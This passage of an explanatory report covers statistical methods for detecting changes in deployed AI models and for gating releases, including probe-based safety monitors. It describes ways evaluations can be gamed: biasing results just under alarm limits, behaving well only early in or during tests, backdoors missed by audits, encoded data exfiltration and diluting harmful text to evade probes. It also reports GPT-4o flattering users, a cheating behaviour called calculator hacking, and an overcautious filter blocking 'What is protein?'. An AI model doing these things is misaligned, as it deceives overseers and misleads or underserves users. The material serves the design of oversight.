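The delay grows with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms, so making that interval ten times longer adds only about 4.6 readings to the delay for a shift of 1. In the two-sided CUSUM above, raising *h* from 5 to 6 lengthens the false-alarm interval from 465 readings to roughly 1,290 and the delay from 10.4 to 12.3.

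Halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it, because each reading carries a quarter as much information about the change. Collecting more data per reading shortens the delay. If a company runs its test four times a week instead of once and averages the results, the noise halves, the same decline is twice as many standard deviations, and the delay in weeks falls to about a quarter. Detection still takes about the same number of test runs, so a gate with a long window may be slow only because someone chose to spread the runs out.

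The best allowance *k* is half the shift the designer most wants to catch. Bourazas points out that a single-reading limit of 3 standard deviations is a CUSUM with *k* at 3 and *h* at zero, which makes it the best possible detector for a shift of six standard deviations. A company that only needs to catch changes of that size has no reason to average.

### How much constant bias each detector tolerates

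CUSUM accumulates only the part of each reading above the allowance *k*, so a lasting bias smaller than *k* never builds up by itself. The limits below show how far a developer who knows the alarm rule could relax its filters without setting off the alarm, assuming that readings contain no noise and that the developer starts from a normal history.

| Detector | Largest constant bias, in standard deviations | Largest total bias over 52 readings |
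|---|---|---|
| Single-reading limit of 3 | 3 | 156 |
| Moving average of 9, limit 1 | 1 | 54 |
| EMA, α = 0.2, limit 0.98 | 0.98 | 55 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 0.5 | 31 |

The total for CUSUM is *h* + 52*k*, because the developer can use up the alarm limit once and the allowance every week. In the chatbot example, a weekly count that averages 10 has a standard deviation of about 3.2 if the requests succeed independently. Over a year, the developer could let through about 490 extra harmful requests under the single-reading limit and about 100 under CUSUM.

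Random noise blurs these limits because it sometimes pushes a biased reading over them. For a lasting shift of 0.25, half the allowance, JMP's *Using ARL to determine the performance of a control chart* gives average delays of 281 readings for the single-reading limit and 139 for CUSUM. An alarm that takes 139 readings to arrive would be hard to tell from a false one. Choosing *k* therefore means deciding how much permanent deterioration to accept, and a regulator might not want to leave that decision to the developer's statisticians.

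### Change detection on deployed language models

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should run alarms of this kind on deployed models to track, for instance, how often a model refuses requests or makes things up. An alarm could lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. Xie also warns that successive readings from a deployed model depend on each other, because users adapt to its answers and its tools feed results back into later prompts. Most tests so far have used artificial changes, whose timing the researchers know.

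The simplest thing to detect is any change at all in the model behind a commercial service. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, average the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible first words, and can detect a single step of further training. Many services hide those probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts on which two first words are nearly tied in probability. When the model's randomness is at its lowest setting, a tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the words disappears from the answers.

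Chauvin and colleagues watched 53 services for 23 days, sampling each prompt three times a day. To count as a persistent change, the difference from the original answers had to stay below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight services met this condition. The rule filters out brief disturbances, but it cannot confirm a change before the change's fourth day. One of the eight changes matches a provider's public announcement that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one, and two others may reflect a similar replacement. Nobody knows the true dates of the rest, so the trial gives neither a detection delay nor a false-alarm interval. The researchers put the cost of hourly monitoring at $0.52 per service per year, so frequent readings are affordable.

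Safety classifiers, which score prompts as harmful or harmless, can fail when the prompts change. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) fed four classifiers a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as known jailbreaks or harmful requests in Singlish. A monitor compared the spread of the latest 100 or 200 scores with the spread at the start of the stream. In 86.8% of 800 trials, it detected the change and raised no alarm on a matching stream that had not changed. With a window of 100 scores, it detected the change after an average of 39.7 new prompts, when their scores filled about 40% of the window.

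The delay varied widely with the type of prompt. For the classifier Llama Guard, it was about 28 prompts for machine-generated attack strings and 94 for Singlish. False alarms occurred on between 2.0% and 9.5% of unchanged streams, depending on the classifier. An alternative monitor that accumulates evidence like a gambler's winnings reduced the false-alarm rate to between 0% and 1%, but it caught only 57% to 77% of the changes for the two larger classifiers. On more varied traffic, the first monitor's false-alarm rate rose 5.4-fold until Leong recalibrated it. The changes tested were drastic, from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a gradual loss of accuracy would probably take much longer to detect.

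Itkin applied the theory within a single answer, to measure how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model produces after it starts making things up and before the alarm sounds. The data were 2,700 answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. With a false-alarm interval of 100 tokens and an estimated 3.5 units of information per token, the shortest delay possible in theory is ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. The best detector, a neural network whose output fed a CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens.

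That figure covers only the 24% of cases it caught. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting the rest of the answer, the detectors' average delays were between 56 and 66 tokens. A published delay can look short because the detector misses the difficult cases. The false-alarm interval was also very short for practical use. A typical answer in the data has about 120 tokens, so the monitor would raise a false alarm roughly once per answer.

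Most of the gap between 11.5 tokens and the floor came from the network's score, which carried only 0.78 units of information per token, less than a quarter of the estimated 3.5. Without accumulation, a simple linear score took 30.8 tokens to detect the change and a better score took 17.9. Adding CUSUM to the better score saved another 4.5 tokens. It therefore makes sense to improve a slow monitor's score before adjusting how the monitor accumulates it.

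Choosing what to measure is harder when nobody knows what will change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that revises its guess about the change as readings come in. The monitor bets on its current guess and raises an alarm when its winnings pass a limit. With enough baseline data, a limit of 500 keeps the false-alarm interval at 500 or more, however the monitor chooses its bets. In the paper's tests, 30 baseline examples were enough to control false alarms well.

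One test used a real model update at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI system drafts doctors' notes. Monitors that revised their estimates detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed measure. The update had made the notes more concise, and many of the doctors considered it an improvement. A gate that withdrew the model in response to this correct alarm would therefore have removed the version those doctors preferred.

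### The Claude faults of August 2025

The best-documented case of slow detection in a deployed model involves three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often.

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the misrouting began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users complained from early August, but Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. According to the status notice reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic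 status* (2025), the impact increased from 29 August and the fault ended on 4 September, 30 days after it began. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported that the company had identified the root causes.

The fault's size helps explain why a routine test could miss it. Suppose a company had run a daily test through the same servers its customers used, with a usual score of 75% and the Qwen set-up's standard deviation of 1.4 points. The drop in its score would depend on how many of the affected answers changed from right to wrong.

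| Requests affected | Right answers that turn wrong, among those affected | Fall in score | Shift, in standard deviations | Average CUSUM delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | All | 0.6 points | 0.43 | About 50 days |
| 0.8% | One in ten | 0.06 points | 0.04 | About 450 days, close to the false-alarm interval |
| 16% | All | 12 points | 8.6 | 1 day |
| 16% | One in ten | 1.2 points | 0.86 | About 13 days |

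Even a well-designed CUSUM would probably have raised no alarm during the first 24 days, however badly the fault affected the answers. In the final week it would have detected a severe fault immediately but probably missed a mild one. A test run only on correctly configured servers would never have shown a drop.

A larger sample could have detected the fault sooner. Suppose the company could grade 10,000 live answers a day, of which 500 are normally bad. If every answer affected by the 0.8% fault were bad, the daily count would rise to about 576, a shift of roughly 3.5 standard deviations, and any of the detectors above would raise an alarm within two or three days. However, it is hard to grade that many live answers reliably, and a mild fault would still take longer to detect.

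The complaints came from real use, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the overlapping faults produced a confusing mixture of complaints. A single fault might have formed a recognisable pattern sooner. An average over all complaints can show that something is wrong, but identifying the fault requires separate counts for each model, server type and symptom. Each of those counts has fewer readings, so it takes longer to show a real change.

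A later fault at the same company shows that waiting does not help if the test is insensitive. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's answers. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had found no decline in quality. A broader set of tests, run during a later investigation, showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

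## Release decisions that collect evidence over time

An alarm on a deployed model can run for as long as the model is in use, but testing for a release decision has to end. A developer can fix the number of test sessions in advance, or watch the results come in and stop when they look clear enough. Stopping early saves time and money, but with ordinary statistics it also makes an unsafe model much more likely to pass.

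### Checking until the result is good

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive, meaning that it finds an effect where there is none, if it is run only once. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) gives the chance of at least one false positive in ten separate tests as about 40%, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. Repeated checks of one growing set of data overlap, so the risk rises less. With equally spaced checks and normally distributed data, it is about 19% for ten checks and about 37% for a hundred.

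Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who checks continuously is certain to get a false positive eventually. Results fluctuate by chance, so a person who keeps checking through bad results and stops at the first good one may simply have stopped at a lucky fluctuation. *p-value peeking and estimating extrema* (2020) quotes a 1954 description of this practice as "sampling to reach a foregone conclusion".

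Websites have the same problem with A/B testing, which compares two versions of a page on live visitors. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), repeated checks can push the false-positive rate well above its nominal level. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulated survey in which every answer was decided by a coin toss. The researchers checked for an effect after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The ordinary test's false-positive rate rose far above 5%, while the rate for a version built for repeated checking stayed below 5%.

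In a release decision, the harmful false positive is finding that an unsafe model is safe. Averaging over time does not prevent this error if the developer can check the average every evening and launch on the first day the average passes.

### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the mathematician Abraham Wald published a test that allows for a check after every observation. Suppose a company is willing to release a chatbot that breaks its rules in 1% of sessions, but not one that does so in 2%. It accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a 1% model and a 5% risk of approving a 2% model. After each session, it works out how probable the result was at each of the two rates, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running sum that starts at zero:

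- A violation is twice as probable at 2% as at 1%, so it adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.69.
- A clean session is slightly less probable at 2%, so it adds ln(0.98/0.99), or about −0.010.

The company rejects the model if the sum reaches ln(0.95/0.05), which is 2.94, and approves it if the sum falls to −2.94. Otherwise it runs another session. One violation cancels about 68 clean sessions, which gives the following boundaries.

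| Violations so far | Session at which the model passes, if there are no more violations | Model fails if it reaches this count by session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | – |
| 3 | 498 | – |
| 5 | 637 | 56 |
| 10 | 983 | 402 |

Five violations in quick succession are therefore enough to reject the model, while approval takes at least 291 sessions. CUSUM, the detector from the previous section, is the same sum with a floor at zero instead of an approval boundary.

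The expected length of the test is the sum's average end point divided by its average step per session. For a model with a true rate of 1%, the average step is 0.01 × 0.693 − 0.99 × 0.01015, or about −0.0031. The sum finishes near −2.94 in 95% of tests and near 2.94 in the other 5%, so its average end point is about −2.65. The test therefore takes about 850 sessions on average. For a model with a 2% rate, it takes about 680. A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs about 1,550 sessions for any model.

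Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer sessions on average when the model's true violation rate is either of the two being compared. When the true rate lies between them, the evidence is more ambiguous. Testing a model that breaks the rules in 1.4% of sessions would take about 1,230 sessions on average, and an unlucky test could run far longer. *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, a US Census Bureau report, points out that the boundaries are also slightly approximate. Each violation makes the sum jump by 0.69, so it usually overshoots the upper boundary.

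Engineers have long used the method to accept or reject equipment. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), a guide from the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center, applies it to devices that must survive 20 hours of use. Even with a lenient error limit of 12.8%, testers cannot accept the devices until 20 in a row have survived.

### Why a gate needs a minimum duration

A developer can exploit Wald's test because it ends soonest for models that behave well at the start. Suppose a model's true violation rate is 2%, and the developer turns on stricter filters for the first 291 sessions so that all of them are clean. The model then passes every time, although without the stricter filters it would pass only 5% of the time. In a fixed test of 1,550 sessions with a limit of 22 violations, the same trick would succeed about 30% of the time, because the other 1,259 sessions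 still count.

One remedy is to let the test reject a model at any time but approve it only after a minimum number of sessions. With a minimum of 1,000, the developer's trick works about one time in four, and with 2,000 it works less than one time in ten. The company loses most of the reduction in sessions for good models, which would otherwise pass after about 850, but it still rejects bad ones quickly.

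The minimum should be in days as well as sessions, because a company can run 2,000 automated sessions in an afternoon, and strict filters cost it little unless they have to stay on for months. (A model that recognises tests and behaves well only in them can pass whatever the minimum is.)

Wald's method corrects for repeated looks at one test but not for repeated tests. A developer that submits ten 2% models still has about a 40% chance of at least one approval, whatever the minimum.

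### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

Wald's guarantee depends on a stopping rule that the company sets in advance and then follows. But a launch date may move, or a regulator may ask for another week of data. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a book by Ramdas and Wang, describes "anytime-valid" methods, which let people stop collecting data at any time, including for reasons nobody anticipated. These methods are based on the e-value, a measure of evidence against a hypothesis that stays valid however often people look at the data.

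An e-value is easiest to understand as a bettor's wealth. The bettor starts with $1 and bets against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If the wealth grows a lot, the hypothesis is probably false.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the chatbot is unsafe, with violations in at least 2% of sessions. The bettor bets on clean sessions. Each clean session multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.0102, and each violation halves it. At a rate of exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.98 × 1.0102 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 1, so the bettor should expect no profit. At a higher rate, the bettor should expect a loss.

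After 200 clean sessions the wealth is $7.62. A violation then cuts it to $3.81, and another 164 clean sessions bring it past $20. By Ville's inequality, the chance that fair bets ever turn $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. The company can therefore stop at $20 and call the model safe with at most a 5% risk of error, however often it has checked the results. For an error limit α, the wealth must reach 1/α.

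The logarithm of this wealth is Wald's sum with the sign reversed. Wald's test would have approved the same model five sessions earlier, but the betting method lets the company stop and resume as it likes. The company can also change the size of its bets as results come in, provided it fixes each bet before seeing the session it applies to. Poor bets make the wealth grow slowly but do not weaken the error limit.

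### Sequential audits of AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI, though not yet as a complete release gate. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, used them to decide whether to abandon a single task. While an agent works, a separate verifier model scores each step. E-valuator estimates how many times more probable the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and stops the run when this ratio passes a limit. Because the ratio is an estimate, a limit of 1/α loses its guarantee. The researchers instead recorded the highest ratio in each of a set of successful runs and set the limit above most of those values. A few hundred runs were enough.

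E-valuator was tested on six sets of problems with three agents. On HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the limit on false alarms was set so that at most 40% of successful runs would be stopped. Acting on the verifier's raw scores stopped 84% of failing runs and 60% of successful ones, while E-valuator stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with a 30% limit, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the alternatives took at least 6.8. Rejecting three in ten good models would hardly be acceptable in a release decision, but here a false alarm wastes only one task.

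Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, asked whether a model still behaves like the version that an auditor approved. The auditor sends the same prompt to both versions and scores both answers, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on the earlier answers, then bets on the difference:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(new version's score)) / e^ε

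Here φ is the network's output and ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. If ε is zero and φ is 0.2 for the old version's answer and 0.1 for the new version's, the wealth grows by 10%. The auditor reports a change when the wealth reaches 1/α.

Richter and colleagues trained the safety out of three models and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts and α at 5%, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. Comparisons of a model with itself gave false alarms less than 5% of the time. In a separate experiment on translation, Llama 3 was replaced by a model that translated much better, and the test detected the change in nearly every run after only 100 prompts. The researchers warn that the test can miss isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only in response to a particular trigger.

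Zhou and colleagues studied auditors who choose each test case based on earlier results, as people usually do when they look for weaknesses. A weakness here is a group of cases, at least 5% of the total, on which the system scores below a required level. One bettor wagers that such a group exists, and the system fails if that bettor wins enough. A second bettor wagers that the auditor's search will not find one, and the system passes if that bettor wins.

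In a simulation with science questions, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 answers to prove it. Auditors who followed a fixed plan often missed the weakness and passed the system. The researchers also audited a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the required 83%, but only 58% of the time in one of the 28 categories. A gate based on the overall average would have passed the system. The adaptive auditor used the text of the queries and the results so far to learn to concentrate on the weak categories.

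In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues give a mathematical argument for a minimum duration. Suppose the auditor has a budget of 200 cases to find a weakness. They prove that before the 200th case, a valid test's chance of passing a good system cannot exceed its error limit, which is the highest chance it may have of passing a bad one. With a 5% limit, a good system would have at most a 5% chance of passing early, because the auditor may change tactics at any point and find a weakness near the end. The test can still fail a system early, because a weakness that the auditor has already proved will not go away.

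Tests like these look for failures that someone has thought to score. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how likely the next session is to show a type of failure the developer has never seen. The bettor bets that the next session won't show one. At first the bettor loses because almost every failure is new, so the method spreads the bettor's money over bets that start at different times.

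The researchers tried this on records of real coding sessions, in which an AI judge had sorted the failures into 538 types. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a new type of failure. A variant that relied mostly on automatic labels needed only 896 verified labels, but 8,943 sessions. A 10% tolerance is loose for a release decision. Li and colleagues also say that no amount of sampling can rule out a failure that is too harmful to accept but too rare to appear in the sample.

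Their basic guarantee also assumes that test sessions come from the same mix of tasks as real use, and that this mix stays fixed. Under that assumption, 3,000 sessions in one day provide as much evidence as 3,000 over three months.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The flattering GPT-4o update from the opening section shows where that assumption can fail. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and it released the update because of the good signals from users.

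OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably have made the mistake look safer, because the users' approval was real and more users would have produced the same favourable average with a smaller margin of error. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

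Adding more users to a test cannot supply this missing information. A test with 3,000 people for one day and a test with 100 people for 30 days both produce 3,000 days of use, but only the longer one can show whether people still trust the model in the fourth week, or have come to rely on it too much. A release decision that depends on such effects needs data from the same people over time.

The rollback is weaker evidence for a long trial than it may seem. OpenAI's account does not give the length of the A/B test, and the problem became obvious two days after the full release, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A short test that measured flattery might have caught the problem, and a longer test might still have missed it if it counted only thumbs-up ratings.

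OpenAI announced several changes afterwards:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only testers' impressions and the A/B results are good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Some updates will go through an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try the model and comment on it before launch.
- Feedback will give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

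Only the last of these uses time directly, and none sets a minimum length for a trial.

OpenAI has since developed a way to test a new model on realistic conversations before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an older model, removed the last answer, had the new model write another, and counted misbehaviour in the new answers. The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating that the researchers call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute that error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system.

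The method replaces only one answer, so it may miss effects that build up as a user and a model adapt to each other. Early experiments with several turns brought no meaningful improvement, but a few turns cover far less than a month of use. Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this variation, but a single week still seems a poor basis for comparing two models, however many conversations it contains.

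How long a trial should last depends on how slowly harm becomes visible. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a "blind period" between making a decision and learning whether it was right. For card fraud, this period lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make, and in medicine it can last years. If outcomes take eight weeks to arrive, a 12-week trial ends with complete results for only its first four weeks. Indirect signs can provide some evidence before outcomes arrive. In simulations on about 590,000 transactions, Solozobov's monitor caught every change in the kind of transactions coming in, but it missed cases where the transactions looked the same and different ones were fraudulent.

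### Staged release in 2026

A staged release gives a model to a few users first and widens access later, so the developer can collect measurements from real use while a mistake still affects few people. The Information reports that Anthropic shared Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, with selected partners in April 2026 instead of releasing it to the public. OpenAI similarly restricted the release of GPT-5.6 in June, at the request of the White House. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

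The preview went to 20 partners, and the government approved access "customer by customer", in the words of a memo by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Quartz, 2026). A related executive order from the same month told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme giving the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before their wider release (Fortune, 2026). The order sets a maximum period for early access, but a gate against gaming or slow harms needs a minimum trial length.

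The government had announced that it would evaluate new models but had not yet explained how, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The preview was therefore more like a series of permissions than a sequential test, which needs a measurement and a stopping rule chosen before the first reading. The choice of users also limits what such a preview can reveal. Twenty trusted partners may be well placed to notice dangerous hacking abilities, but they would probably not have noticed a chatbot flattering lonely people.

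OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step towards broad availability within weeks but objected to making it the default. It complained that the process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". A minimum duration likewise delays access to every good model, and the delay does the most harm when those waiting include people who would use the model to repair software before attackers find the flaws.

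## Smoothing the alarms of a live monitor

A release trial can take weeks, but a monitor on a running model has to work while the model is still writing its answer. The monitor can take a reading at every token. At 50 tokens a second, an average over 16 tokens covers about a third of a second, so averaging adds almost no delay. The difficulty is choosing a window long enough to smooth out stray readings but short enough to detect a brief harmful passage in a long harmless text.

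### What a probe reads

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation *a* by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the results, plus a constant *b*:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The sum *z* is a logit, which the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts into a probability that the text is harmful. A logit of 0 means 50%, 6 means 99.8% and −4 means 1.8%. Developers set the weights by training the probe on examples labelled harmful or harmless.

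Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model already computes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

The operator then has to turn thousands of readings into one decision. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three ways to do this: use only the last token, average the scores of all tokens, or let the probe learn how much weight to give each token.

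### Averaging over 16 tokens

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues work at Anthropic, and their system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During training, their probe averages the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens of a harmless answer each have a logit of −4 and one stray token has a logit of 6. By itself, the stray token would give a 99.8% probability of harm. The average logit over all 16 tokens is −3.4, which gives 3%. At least seven of the 16 tokens would need the higher logit to push the probability above 50%.

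In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with an EMA, because an EMA requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores. *LEAD-Drift* (2026) gives a common conversion, α = 2/(W + 1), where W is the window length. A 16-token window corresponds to an α of about 0.12, and an α of 0.5 corresponds to a window of only three tokens.

Training is also difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that shared opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore weight each position's error in proportion to e raised to the power of its averaged logit. A position with an average of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. The probe is penalised very little for rating the opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident alarm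 anywhere in a harmless exchange.

The researchers tested these two choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful information. They set every probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe trained with neither smoothing nor weighting let through the largest number of harmful answers. Adding either technique improved it, and using both worked best. Results improved as the window grew to about 16 tokens and got worse beyond that. They used an EMA for evaluation, so the comparison seems mainly to show the value of smoothing during training.

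Smoothing can't correct a classifier that misjudges a whole topic, and it has little to average when a prompt is only a few words long. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" had triggered the filters of Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model.

### A short passage in a long text

A window that is too long has the opposite fault. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes for Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. For the long inputs, they inserted a harmful request before, after or between large collections of program code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These were the results on long inputs:

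| How the probe combined its token scores | Harmful requests missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the whole input | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average of the whole input | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Peak of an EMA, α = 0.5 | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over any ten tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The results differ so much because averaging over a long input dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose 50 consecutive tokens in an input of 100,000 are harmful, and that harmful tokens score 0.9 and ordinary ones 0.1. The mean is (50 × 0.9 + 99,950 × 0.1)/100,000, or 0.1004. Without the harmful passage it would be 0.1. If code about networks scores even 0.001 higher on average than code about spreadsheets, that difference is larger than the 0.0004 the harmful passage adds.

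The EMA reacts quickly. With α at 0.5, it rises from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 over the first three harmful tokens, so it passes a threshold of 0.75 at the third. But three stray high scores in a row have the same effect. If 1% of ordinary tokens score 0.9 by accident, independently of each other, a harmless input of 100,000 tokens has about a 9% chance of containing such a run. At 900,000 tokens, the chance is 59%. The peak of a short average becomes less reliable as the input gets longer, because there are more places where such a run can occur.

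With a ten-token average, nine of the ten tokens would have to be strays to pass 0.75. The designer can therefore lower the threshold to 0.5, which takes five strays out of ten. The chance of that happening anywhere in 100,000 tokens is below 0.25%. The 50 harmful tokens would still trigger the alarm even if only half of them scored high. Real strays tend to cluster, since neighbouring tokens often belong to the same sentence, so the true chance of a false alarm is higher.

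With attention weighting, the probe learns to give some tokens more influence than others. Suppose two of ten tokens reveal the request and score 0.9, while the other eight, words such as "the" and "of", score 0.1. The plain average is 0.26. If each revealing token has ten times the weight of the others, the average becomes 0.67. In the whole input, however, each of the 50 harmful tokens would need about 2,000 times the weight of an ordinary token to bring the average to 0.5. That probably explains why attention over the whole input still missed 87.88%. An attention probe trained on long inputs missed only 1.34%, with 1.17% false alarms, but this training cost 22 times as much.

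The probes in the table differ in architecture as well as averaging. The mean and the EMA use the same kind of linear probe, while the other two pass the activations through a small neural network first. The fairest comparisons are therefore between the first and third rows, and between the second and fourth. Kramár and colleagues also chose each probe's threshold on short prompts. A higher threshold would probably have suited the EMA better on long inputs but led to more missed requests.

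They also tried probes that use only the highest-scoring single tokens, without averaging. These missed at most 1.73% of harmful long inputs, but their false-alarm rates ranged from 1.85% to 82.14%. The two with the lowest false-alarm rates were trained with ten-token windows, which fits Anthropic's finding that smoothing helps during training.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) proposed taking the highest of many short averages in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed the EMA version in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, to stop noise from hiding a small dangerous part of a long prompt. They chose an α of 0.5 because it did best in preliminary experiments.

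### Matching the window to the event

These results suggest that the window should be about as long as the event the monitor is meant to detect, and that the monitor should use the highest average over all window positions. Suppose a harmful passage of *L* tokens raises each token's score by one standard deviation of the ordinary noise. Lengthening the window up to *L* tokens reduces the noise without weakening the signal, but tokens beyond that dilute the signal faster than they reduce the noise. In units of the average's own noise, the passage raises the average over a window of *W* tokens by √*W* when *W* is at most *L*, and by *L*/√*W* when *W* is larger.

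| Window, in tokens | Rise caused by a 50-token passage, in standard deviations of the average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 7.1 |
| 200 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 |

To keep false alarms to about 1% of ordinary 100,000-token inputs, the threshold has to be about 5.2 standard deviations above the usual level, because the windowed average has 100,000 chances to be high by luck. Averages over windows of 27 to 92 tokens would typically exceed that threshold, so the designer only needs to guess the length of the passage to within a factor of about two.

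If the length of the passage is unknown, the monitor can run several windows at once. Three windows can cover passages of ten, a hundred and a thousand tokens, and sharing the 1% allowance among them raises the threshold only slightly, from 5.2 to about 5.4. CUSUM, the running sum from earlier sections, needs no fixed window because it accumulates for as long as the scores stay high.

The choice also depends on the alarm's purpose. In the example, a 50-token window would typically raise the alarm at the 37th harmful token, which is too late if the dangerous part is in the first 20. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that smuggle data out in encoded form. Its live alarm uses the highest score over a burst of five tokens, and the mean is used only for later audits.

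Events also vary in length with the kind of misuse. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, marked the stretch between an agent's first harmful commitment and its completion of the harmful goal. The median stretch was 10 messages when a user had divided the goal into innocent-looking requests, and two when the harmful instruction came through a tool, such as in an email the agent had opened. The benchmark counts an alarm as successful only if it falls within the stretch, because nobody can recall leaked data. Some of the 17 monitor configurations distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones well, but all were poor at raising the alarm within the stretch when the user had divided the goal.

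### Passing suspicious traffic to a slower classifier

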